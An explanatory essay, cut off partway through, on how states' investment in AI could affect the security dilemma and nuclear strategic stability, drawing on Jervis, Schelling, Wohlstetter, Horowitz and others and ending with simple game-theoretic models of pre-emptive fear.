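# AI Investment, the Security Dilemma and Strategic Stability between Nuclear-Armed States

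## Strategic stability and the security dilemma: the basic ideas

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of nuclear retaliation against any state that attacks a nuclear-armed rival. Artificial intelligence (AI) may weaken that threat, or appear to, by helping armed forces find hidden missiles, sift warning data and fight faster. More general systems might also bring military advantages that nobody can yet specify. Even if a state invests in AI only to protect itself or to grow richer, a rival may fear for its own deterrent. The rival may then build more weapons, prepare to fire them sooner, or consider attacking before the other state gains an advantage.

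A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe, whatever the first state intended. Strategic stability exists when no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first or to race to expand its forces. Both ideas took shape in the study of international politics early in the Cold War, and most writing on AI and nuclear weapons still uses them.

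### The security dilemma

John Herz (1950) coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them must protect themselves, so they gather power. This makes their neighbours less secure, so the neighbours prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. It can happen even when no group is greedy. Herz thought the pattern had existed through most of known history and that the atomic stand-off of 1950 was merely its extreme case.

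Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, brought the idea closer to a theory by setting out conditions that make the dilemma severe or almost absent. He began with Rousseau's stag hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they catch a stag. A hunter who chases a rabbit gets a poorer meal and leaves the others with nothing. All the hunters rank the outcomes the same way, from best to worst: sharing a stag, catching a rabbit while the others wait, everyone chasing rabbits, and waiting while someone else runs off. They can still end up with rabbits, because each will wait only if he trusts the others to wait. In arms policy, the best outcome is mutual disarmament and the worst is being disarmed among armed neighbours.

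Cooperation is harder for states than for the hunters in the stag hunt. A government that is content today cannot bind its successors to stay content. This creates a commitment problem for a rising state, which cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. The means states use to protect themselves also threaten other states, unlike bars on a house's windows, which alarm only burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also cut off Germany's colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended.

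In Jervis's account, the main driver of the security dilemma is how much harm a state would suffer if it trusted a rival wrongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see, but one that a single surprise attack could destroy must react to the first ambiguous sign, and its reaction alarms others. Anything that affects a nuclear deterrent is so sensitive because the deterrent gives its owner time to wait.

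### Jervis's four cases

How much one state's gain in safety reduces another's depends on two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, given current technology. Jervis split it into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The answer shapes arms races. To illustrate his reasoning with invented figures, suppose 50 cents is enough. One state adds $100 million of arms, its rival restores its own safety with $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and the increases shrink towards a combined total of $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the responses rise to $150 million, then $225 million, and keep growing. The second question is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does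 better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack. The answer to that question matters most in a crisis.

The other variable is distinguishability, or whether other states can tell defensive or civilian capabilities from offensive ones. When they can, a peaceful state can buy arms to protect itself without alarming others, and a state that starts buying offensive arms reveals its aggressive intent.

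Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". No state can reliably block a large nuclear attack, so its protection comes from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When both sides have it, attacking makes no sense, and for Jervis the effect is the same as if defence had the advantage. A missile that can only destroy cities then counts as defensive, because its owner would fire it only in retaliation. Offensive weapons are those that could prevent the other side from retaliating, including accurate warheads meant for counterforce (attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities), forces that hunt missile submarines, and even defences that protect one's own population.

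Combining the two variables gives four cases, each with a nuclear version.

| Conditions | Expected result | Nearest historical case | Nuclear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence ahead; arms look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy what aggressors buy, and attack is the best protection | Europe before 1914 | Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles |
| Defence ahead; arms look alike | A milder dilemma: new arms help their owner more than they hurt its neighbour | Most periods of history | Well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each, and no belief in limited nuclear war |
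| Offence ahead; rivals can tell arms apart | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; build-ups give warning | None given | Both sides rely on missile submarines and both have learned to hunt them |
| Defence ahead; rivals can tell arms apart | Doubly stable | Europe just after 1900, had its leaders understood their weapons | Missile submarines that nobody can find, and no serious plans for limited nuclear strikes |

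Distinguishing offensive from defensive weapons is the weaker part of Jervis's scheme. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked between the wars that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Tanks carried the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940, but a French armoured reserve could have stopped it. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, which seem clearly defensive, covered its attack on Israel in 1973. Jervis sided with Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary of the early 1930s, who replied that many cases are clear even if the boundary is not. But Jervis's own nuclear example is awkward for this view. A state could reassure its rival by giving up anti-submarine forces, but it may want them to protect shipping in a conventional war or to learn how exposed its own submarines are. AI makes the distinction even harder to draw because it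 has uses in almost every branch of military and civilian life.

Leaders act on the military balance they believe exists, so false beliefs about it can make war more or less likely. In 1914 they thought attack had a great advantage, a lesson they had drawn from Bismarck's short wars, when in fact trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defender. Their mistake still produced arms races and a rush to mobilise. In the 1950s, bombers and early missiles really were vulnerable to a first strike, but Jervis judged that the decade would have been more dangerous had decision makers realised this, because they would have felt more pressure to shoot first. Technical findings about what an AI system can do to a deterrent are therefore not enough to establish its effect on stability. That also requires separate evidence of what the rival's leaders believe and how they respond.

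The theory has gaps, as its author acknowledged. It does not easily explain why the European powers got through several crises before 1914 without a war.

### When threats provoke and when weakness invites attack

Charles Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, treats the dilemma as the rational foundation of what Jervis called the spiral model. In that model, two states that want only security arm against each other, each sees the other's arms as a sign of hostility, and relations become worse than their real differences warrant.

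Much of the harm from the security dilemma arises because governments fail to see how they look to others. When the US Senate examined the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear it, and quoted the proverb that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, any Soviet protest would be an admission of aggressive intent. Jervis used the exchange to show how a government that knows its own intentions are peaceful assumes the other side knows this too, and so concludes that anyone who arms in response must be an aggressor.

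The deterrence model, by contrast, assumes a rival that does want to change the status quo and is watching for an opening. Such a rival sees restraint as weakness, which invites attack. British policy towards Hitler is the standard cautionary example. British leaders believed, partly because of their views on the causes of the First World War, that he wanted only limited and legitimate corrections, and they followed a policy that would have suited a contented Germany. In Jervis's words, that policy "helped destroy Europe". He thought France might have made the opposite mistake in the 1920s, when its large army and quick reactions to German assertiveness risked feeding hostility.

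This is why one policy can look wise to one expert and reckless to another. An arms build-up can prevent war with an aggressor, but it gives a fearful state that is content with the status quo evidence of the hostility it suspected. A concession has the opposite effects, reassuring the fearful state but encouraging the aggressor. People who think they are arguing about missiles or computer chips are often disagreeing about the rival's intentions, which nobody can observe directly. If weapons for attack could be told apart from weapons for defence, a state's purchases would reveal something of its intentions. When the same purchase suits both a defender and an aggressor, governments have to guess.

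### Being able to strike back

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on being able to use nuclear weapons after an attack, not just on having them. Many commentators in the 1950s assumed that deterrence was automatic once both sides had the bomb. One journalist claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters strong enough to stand anywhere outside the bomb crater, the chance that one of them would survive the attack directed at it was about one in a million.

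In his account, a retaliatory force must clear six hurdles. It must operate safely and affordably through years of peace, survive the enemy's attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker can prevent retaliation by making any one of these impossible. The list still helps show where new technology matters. Better surveillance, for instance, can affect the force's survival, and a cyberattack on command networks can affect both the decision to retaliate and its delivery.

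Twenty years later, with missile submarines at sea and missiles in hardened silos, Jervis was much less worried. Deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than one per cent of its national product, and a state could neutralise a rival's spending on first-strike forces by spending far less itself. This does not flatly contradict Wohlstetter, who thought a secure deterrent was hard to achieve and never automatic, but did not call it impossible. Still, their difference in tone bears on the main uncertainty about AI, which is whether protecting a deterrent will stay cheap as the means of finding and hitting it improve.

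A government may want counterforce weapons only to limit the damage if an enemy attacks clumsily. But in a text published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Wohlstetter conceded that such a force might suggest an intention to strike first unless its owner also had a very strong second-strike capability.

A state that doubts its nuclear forces would survive an attack can try to use them sooner. Launch on warning means firing when sensors indicate an attack, before the incoming warheads land. Pre-delegation means authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, so that a strike on the capital or its communications cannot prevent retaliation. Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin (2026), in *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expect states to consider both if new technology threatens their nuclear forces. Both policies strengthen deterrence but increase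 the risk of war by mistake.

The Cold War showed how small the margin for error can be. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely indicated an incoming American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had failed and reported a malfunction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026) discusses both this episode and Perimeter, a Soviet system that came close to automating pre-delegation. On most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it.

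Launch on warning is largely a problem of fixed missiles. Trinkunas and Lin describe the United States as having a launch-on-warning posture. They suggest it could give up its fixed land-based missiles and rely on submarines and aircraft, which would let it wait until nuclear strikes had verifiably landed before deciding how to respond.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Arms-race stability is the absence of strong incentives to expand or improve forces in response to a rival. Definitions vary. Trinkunas and Lin define strategic stability as mutual deterrence and the lack of any rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use, which leaves out arms races. Horowitz's definition requires that any war be a deliberate choice.

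The classic example of a crisis going wrong comes from *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), first published in 1960. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder thinks that of him, and either man may shoot first to avoid being shot. Each man's fear adds to the other's, even though neither wants a fight. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a RAND Corporation paper, examines whether the same thing could happen between rational players.

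Schelling's remedy was to remove the advantage of shooting first. Two gunfighters could each kill the other, but this equality made neither safe, because the quicker man lived. If both had been sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would have gained by drawing first. A nuclear balance is stable in Schelling's sense only when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. Having equal numbers of weapons is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

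He concluded that a higher ceiling on both sides' missiles can make a first strike harder, which many supporters of disarmament found perverse. Suppose a state needs 100 missiles left after an enemy's first strike in order to deter it, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the state starts with 200 missiles, the enemy must fire a little over 200 to bring it below 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. The result depends on these assumptions, though. A missile with several accurate warheads can threaten several silos, and Jervis thought that relying on such missiles could recreate the worst of his four cases.

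A weapon's effect on stability has to be worked out, and it can change. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, gave the reconnaissance satellite as an example. It is stabilizing if it mainly warns a defender and destabilizing if it mainly gives an attacker targets, and a satellite that provides warning one year may turn out to be a targeting aid the next. He also insisted that enemies share an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, even when they distrust each other completely. Many hopes for managing AI between rivals rest on that claim.

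### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike. It launches a preventive attack because it expects the enemy to be much stronger later. Writers do not always distinguish between the terms, and Horowitz uses both in a single paragraph on stability, but the two kinds of attack have different motives and different remedies.

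The summer of 1914 is an example of pre-emptive pressure. Once war seemed likely, each side believed that whoever moved first could break into the other's territory and disrupt its mobilisation, and each knew the other believed it too. Pre-emption was not the only motive for the war, however. The American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, Operation Midnight Hammer, are a recent example of a preventive attack. Trinkunas and Lin cite the operation for its use of cyber capabilities and do not classify it as preventive or pre-emptive, but it fits the definition of a preventive attack because Iran had no nuclear weapon to fire and the danger lay in what it might later build.

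Bismarck, as Jervis quotes him, compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death. He also said that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment. Secure retaliatory forces remove much of the motive for pre-emption, because a state loses little by waiting. They do less to remove the preventive motive if a state expects its rival's future technology to defeat those forces. The commitment problem then returns, because the rising state cannot bind itself today to how it will use that technology.

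### Three kinds of investment in AI

"AI" covers activities that threaten a rival in different ways. One is the use of AI in nuclear command and warning, where software looks for missile launches in sensor data, advises leaders, or helps pass orders. The main danger is error. There is almost no data from real nuclear attacks, so developers must train such systems on simulations, and operators may trust the output too much to reject a false alarm as Petrov did. However, Horowitz points out that quicker detection could give leaders more time to think, and that armed forces have strong reasons to avoid systems that might start a nuclear war by accident. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, an understanding that covers only this kind of AI.

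One state's use of AI in conventional forces and intelligence could make a rival doubt its second-strike capability, even if neither changes its nuclear forces. Drones and linked sensors might track mobile missile launchers, and better pattern recognition might help find submarines. Faster conventional fighting could also make leaders fear being defeated before they have time to make a considered decision. Horowitz doubts that tracking would easily lead to a successful strike. He also proposes that the less confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its own nuclear systems. If so, one country's surveillance programme could push another towards automated warning. He offers this as theory and says that states have not yet used AI enough in the nuclear domain to test it.

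General frontier AI development is the effort to build the most capable systems for any purpose. Private companies do much of this work for commercial customers. Its most ambitious goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Horowitz uses the term for AI that can follow broad instructions and design its own algorithms to solve new problems, but he sets it aside to study specific military uses. A rival can fear a data centre full of AI chips only for what it might later produce, because the data centre itself does not target the rival's missiles. This fear is therefore closer to the logic of preventive attack and the commitment problem than to the mutual fear of surprise attack.

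### The states concerned

The United States and China are the central pair because they lead in AI and China has long had the smaller nuclear force, which gives it more reason to worry about surviving a first strike. The United States and Russia have the largest arsenals and the longest experience of managing them together. India and Pakistan are neighbours with a history of wars and crises, and India must also think about China. Trinkunas and Lin use India and Pakistan to illustrate the stability-instability paradox, in which nuclear weapons, by making all-out war too dangerous, can leave more room for violence below that level, such as attacks on India by armed groups that Pakistan sponsors.

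## The theoretical case that AI investment alarms rivals

The argument that AI investment endangers strategic stability has four steps, and a reader can accept some and reject others. First, a state invests in AI. Second, a rival cannot tell what the investment will produce. Third, the rival begins to doubt that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, now or in a few years. Fourth, it responds by building more weapons, preparing to fire them sooner, automating more of its nuclear system, or attacking.

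### What each link requires

The rival has to notice the investment and connect it with nuclear forces. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects separate papers on how a contest for AGI might affect peace. Two of the contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, expect breakthroughs to stay fairly public because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicise their advances. Connecting those advances with nuclear forces is harder than noticing them, because a foreign company's new model does not itself track submarines. A government must suppose that the model's general capability will lead to a particular military capability. James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that even superintelligence would end a nuclear-armed state's ability to retaliate.

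The argument also requires uncertainty to turn into fear, which may not happen. A government that does not know what its rival's AI can do may assume the worst, as Sarah Kreps expects, but it may also assume that little will come of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. Uncertainty can also restrain the leading state. Vaynman and Volpe argue that a government with a temporary lead would not know how large the lead was or how long it would last, and so would have less reason to attempt anything dramatic.

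The rival must also fear for its second-strike force. A state can be deeply unsure about its rival's AI and still expect enough of its own missiles to survive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe AI capability as a series of numbered levels. Advocates of racing seem to imagine one level that lets a state dominate everybody below it. Perhaps no such level exists, and a state at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one just behind. A close follower could also catch up by stealing or copying the leader's technology. If so, a modest lead is little cause for alarm, though a rival that believes in a decisive level will be alarmed anyway.

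Finally, leaders must think that responding is better than waiting. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that war requires two conditions. The competition must give leaders a motive to use force, such as insecurity or a feeling of invincibility. Deterrence must also fail, meaning that leaders judge force a good idea despite the harm it would probably bring. Most writing on AI and war concentrates on the motive, but states have often been hostile to each other without going to war.

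Responses short of war have lower requirements than an attack on the rival's AI programme. A government will order more missiles if it can afford them and thinks they will survive. It will shorten its launch times if it trusts its warning sensors, or if it fears losing its weapons more than it fears a false alarm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a frightened nuclear power to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Before attacking the rival's AI programme, leaders must believe both that the attack would work and that they could live with the retaliation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over apparently harmless research, though they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

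Russia's Status-6, a planned nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast, illustrates the last two links. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, interpret it as a response to Russian fears that American counterforce weapons and missile defences were undermining Moscow's ability to retaliate. Russia could not match those systems, so it turned to an autonomous weapon that might get past them. But the fear came from missiles and interceptors rather than from American investment in AI, so the case provides no evidence about the earlier links.

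### Why AI may be a hard case

Governments cannot measure AI capability by photographing and counting it, as they can with missile silos and bombers. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI systems as imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may reach different conclusions about the balance of power. They may underestimate a rival as well as overestimate it. Two states might each go to war expecting to win, and one of them might not know that the other had already broken into its networks.

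The inputs to AI are easier to observe. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, points out that the most capable systems depend on large, power-hungry data centres and on chips from a handful of manufacturers. Outsiders can therefore estimate roughly how much computing power a country has. That estimate is less informative than a missile count, because a country may run data centres abroad, better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and outsiders probably cannot tell from outward signs alone whether the work is civilian or military.

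Vaynman and Volpe argue that if a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to see whether a state is keeping to an arms control limit. If the technology is also used throughout the economy and most of the armed forces, inspections that close would expose military and commercial secrets. AI has both properties, which puts it in what they call a "dead zone", where a state that is keeping to a limit has no easy way to prove it.

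Vaynman and Volpe contrast AI with nuclear energy. International inspectors can visit a power reactor and learn little about the host country's conventional forces, because nuclear work goes on in a few dedicated places. To check a general AI model, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the state used it. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make weapons that outsiders can now recognise harder to distinguish from civilian technology. An uncrewed warship could pass for a cargo ship, and crop-monitoring drones could become a reconnaissance swarm with few changes. In Jervis's scheme, this pushes states towards the two cases in which rivals cannot tell offensive arms from defensive ones. The danger also depends heavily on whether attack or defence would have the advantage, which this argument does not settle.

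Governments can partly choose how easy it is to tell military AI from civilian AI. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos for protection, while their space authorities kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground because they wanted to lift heavier loads. Outsiders could then tell the two apart, although neither government had made the changes for that purpose. Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form a kind of cartel and create similar differences on purpose, for instance by running military AI on its own hardware and isolated networks. But a separate computer network is harder to spot than a missile silo, and a state that wanted to hide military AI could keep it among its civilian systems.

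### When belief is enough

Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that the RAND Corporation held in 2017 with specialists in nuclear security and AI. They concluded that a system for finding and targeting an enemy's launchers could be destabilising merely because others thought it worked. They added that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than a finished one. One possible reason is that a rival still has time to strike or to rush new weapons into service before the system works, but has missed that chance once it does.

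The workshops also showed how hard it is to judge such a system. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on neural networks that learn to make realistic fakes, thought states could protect their launchers by deceiving the tracking software. If specialists at one workshop could not agree, a government will find it even harder to assess a secret foreign programme.

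Mueller argues that deterrence depends less on how close a country is to AGI, or what AGI would do for it, than on what leaders believe about both. He therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. He concedes that the US government has limited influence over such claims, because companies and individuals seeking investment have strong reasons to make dramatic promises. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

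This argument is conditional. It describes what would follow if a government held such a belief, and is not evidence that any particular government does. A state that underestimates AI may instead feel safe when it is not, much as Jervis thought decision makers did in the 1950s, when their bombers were vulnerable. Mueller himself suggests that Beijing may not be alarmed by American progress. It might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the technology and make better use of it, or it might doubt that Washington could control what a private laboratory had built. Rendall and colleagues likewise see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is racing to superintelligence.

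### Would faster progress help?

Kreps, a scholar of international relations, blames ambiguity for the danger. She defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. She expects a long period before AGI arrives in which states are unsure what their rivals have, what they intend and what would provoke them. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Korea, Berlin and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the ambiguous period if others could observe it. Once AGI existed, it might also reduce misunderstanding by simulating how an action such as a blockade would look to the other side. Rivals could run their own simulations with common rules for inputs and outputs, and if the forecasts were similar, their diplomats could work from them.

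Brundage thinks speed is the danger. Companies that compete to be first cut corners on safety and security, and he expects competition to push governments into adopting AI for defence faster than is prudent. In 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Speed also leaves less time for diplomacy. The superpowers took years to develop their ideas about deterrence and confidence-building measures, but AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months. A government that thought its deterrent was about to become useless might feel compelled to strike. Brundage calls such an attack pre-emptive, though it fits the usual definition of preventive. He also fears a "flash war", in which two armed forces' automated systems react to each other before people can intervene, as trading programs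 did in the stock market's flash crash of 2010.

They disagree partly about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Hurrying could shorten a long ambiguous period if the wait is thirty years, but there is hardly any such period to shorten if it is two. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade, which weakens the practical case for hurrying.

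They also disagree about how haste affects the risk in any given year. To use invented figures, suppose each ambiguous year carries a 1% chance of war through misjudgement. The total risk is then about 18% over twenty years and 10% over ten, so moving twice as fast nearly halves it. If haste doubles the yearly risk to 2%, the ten-year risk is also about 18% and the benefit disappears. If haste triples it to 3%, the ten-year risk is about 26%, so the fast route is worse.

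Kreps's plan therefore depends on progress being open as well as fast. She assumes that governments and companies can follow one another's work through published tests, computing power and similar signs. Yet she admits that an open state may lose out to a secretive one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race encourages secrecy, because each side wants to stop the other from copying its ideas. If they are right, speed undermines the openness that makes her plan reassuring.

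Her historical example also gives her little support, because the crises of 1945 to 1962 came after the atomic bomb arrived. The superpowers then needed years to learn how to live with it, which is closer to Brundage's point. There may not even be a clear moment when AGI arrives and the ambiguity ends, since people use the term to mean different things, as Kreps herself notes.

Brundage's argument has a gap too. His evidence of corner-cutting comes from companies that can withdraw a faulty commercial product. Armed forces with nuclear weapons have far more reason to be careful, and he assumes, without showing it, that competition will overcome their caution. His case is still the better of the two. Both authors want shared standards and ways to check what others are doing, which take time to build.

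### Why AI might leave stability intact

Horowitz gives several reasons to think that nuclear-armed states will be careful with AI. Armed forces want systems that work, which rules out systems with serious safety flaws. The difficulty of testing AI thoroughly has been a major obstacle to its adoption in critical American systems. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US Department of Defense promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Armed forces everywhere do rely on computer networks they know to be vulnerable, but Horowitz argues that such a network works well until somebody hacks it, while a badly trained algorithm can fail without any enemy's help.

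Horowitz values the extra time that faster warning could give leaders because people in a hurry rely on what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes as quick, intuitive judgement instead of slower, deliberate thought. The extra time helps only if the algorithm is accurate and leaders use that time to check the warning.

Even uncrewed nuclear weapons might add some stability, because a bomber or submarine that could stay out for months might give a small nuclear power a more reliable second strike. Horowitz also points out that governments already plan for possible defeat in a conventional war, so faster fighting need not take them by surprise. He makes an exception for countries whose conventional and nuclear forces share command networks, because an attack on one could disable the other.

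A state that tests its AI systems thoroughly addresses only some of a rival's fears. Testing makes an accidental launch less likely, but it would do little to reassure a government worried that a surveillance network will find its missiles, because that government fears the network working as intended.

### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz thinks the optimists and the pessimists may both be right, at different times. Early on, people often expect more of a technology than it can deliver. If armed forces adopt it at that point, their operators are prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over better evidence. He cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people did a monitoring task worse with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed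 its bad advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to friendly-fire deaths.

Horowitz thinks this early period is the most dangerous for strategic stability. A state might rely too heavily on a warning algorithm, or take risks in a crisis because it overestimates what its AI surveillance can do.

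Disappointment then sets in and can last even after the technology has improved, which Horowitz calls a trust gap. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns although breech-loading and repeating rifles were available, and their army probably fought worse as a result. A nuclear-armed state that similarly distrusted AI might ignore an algorithm that would have caught a false alarm. With more experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do. Horowitz calls this calibration, and he expects both kinds of mistake to become less common.

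He presents this as a conceptual model and accepts that reality is messier. DVD players, for instance, improved steadily without a burst of inflated expectations, and accidents can put users off a technology they had begun to adopt. Some distrust may even be useful when the task is detecting a missile attack. AI may also be harder to get used to than a rifle because developers keep replacing it, so operators who have learned one system's weaknesses may have to start again with the next.

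The model bears on the dispute about speed. Horowitz thinks slow progress is fairly safe inside a state's own nuclear system, because armed forces will see that the technology is not ready. Fast progress may also be safe if it quickly makes the technology reliable. The greatest risk comes when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy systems that still have serious flaws. This lends Kreps some support, but only on accidents. For surveillance that might expose another country's missiles, Horowitz concludes that slower progress is safer.

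### Does a secure deterrent make states cautious?

Horowitz hypothesizes that a state is more willing to take dangerous risks with AI when it doubts its second-strike capability. A state confident in that capability has little to gain from faster or longer-lasting automated systems, which would add new ways for things to go wrong. A state that expects to lose its forces in a first strike might accept an unreliable system because it could otherwise be unable to retaliate.

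Horowitz offers some suggestive cases. Senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about using AI in core nuclear tasks. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said he wanted people aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because of its nuclear role. Russia, by contrast, has shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might also find automation tempting.

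Russia fits the hypothesis less well than it first appears to. Horowitz traces its interest to a sense of inferiority in conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is different from doubting that its nuclear weapons would survive. Geist and Lohn do find such doubts behind Status-6. But if researchers infer a state's insecurity from the weapons it builds, they cannot use that insecurity to explain the weapons. A fair test needs evidence of how confident leaders felt before they decided to build them.

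Horowitz recognises that regime type is a competing explanation. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and may want fewer people between themselves and a launch, however secure their forces are. We cannot use Russia and North Korea to tell the two explanations apart, because both are autocracies and Horowitz counts both as insecure. A secure autocracy or an insecure democracy would be a better test. Beliefs about accidents could also matter, because a government that thinks skill rather than luck prevented accidental nuclear war in the past will worry less about adding complicated software.

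It would be evidence against the hypothesis if confident states automated nuclear warning or launch before nervous ones did. Over-trust alone could cause this, so the two parts of Horowitz's argument can lead to opposite predictions. It would also be evidence against the hypothesis if a state lost confidence in its deterrent and took no new risks with AI. That result would be harder to interpret, because Horowitz suggests that a larger arsenal or better launch vehicles could reduce the need for dangerous automation, so a frightened state might buy more missiles instead. Researchers would have to compare states that had similar chances to expand their forces, because otherwise almost any outcome could be made to fit the hypothesis.

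Horowitz also expects insecure states to be more reluctant to accept limits on automation. Yet China, with its smaller arsenal, joined the United States in the 2024 understanding on human control. This is only weak evidence against his view, because the two governments gave up little by making the promise and neither can easily check whether the other is keeping it.

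## Formal models of racing, pre-emption and preventive war

Whether fear of a rival's AI leads to an attack or a race depends on how a government weighs several bad outcomes. Game theorists model this choice by giving each outcome a number, assuming that each side seeks the best expected result, and working out what each would do. Such a model can show what an argument has to assume, but it cannot predict what a real government will do. The numbers in the examples here are illustrative unless they come from a named paper.

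### Striking first out of fear

A simple model treats Schelling's householder and burglar as two nuclear-armed states. If neither attacks, each has a loss of 0. A state that strikes first suffers a loss of *a*, because the enemy retaliates with its surviving weapons. A state that is struck first suffers a larger loss, *b*. If a government believes that its enemy is about to strike with probability *q*, its expected loss is *q* × *b* from waiting and *a* from striking, so it strikes if *q* is greater than *a*/*b*.

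If *b* is 100 and the enemy could still do damage of 60 after a first strike (*a* = 60), the government strikes only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 0.6. If better surveillance lets it destroy more of the enemy's missiles, so that *a* falls to 20, the threshold falls to 0.2. A one-in-four chance of attack is then enough to make the government strike, even though it is no more hostile than before. If the enemy's deterrent could survive any first strike intact, *a* would equal *b* and the government would never gain by striking first.

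The enemy can make the same calculation, and it knows that the government's threshold has dropped. In the simplest case, small fears need not then grow through the "multiplier" effect that Schelling analysed. If both sides have a threshold of 0.6 and both know it, a 10% chance that the other attacks through madness or error is far too small to justify striking first. Each can wait, knowing that the other has the same reason to wait. Mutual attack is also a possible outcome, since each would be right to strike if it were sure the other was going to, but the 10% risk alone gives neither side a reason to attack.

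Fear can grow when neither side knows how tempted the other is. Suppose each government believes the following about its enemy:

| Chance | Kind of enemy |
|---|---|
| 10% | Attacks whatever happens |
| 15% | Strikes if it puts the danger above 0.08 |
| 25% | Strikes if it puts the danger above 0.2 |
| 50% | Strikes if it puts the danger above 0.6 |

Suppose 90% of possible enemies prefer peace and the other 10% would attack regardless. A 10% chance of attack is enough to provoke enemies who attack when they put the risk of being attacked above 8%, which raises the chance to 25%. That provokes enemies with a threshold of 20%, and the chance rises to 50%. It stops there, at five times its initial level, because 50% is not enough to provoke the calmest enemies.

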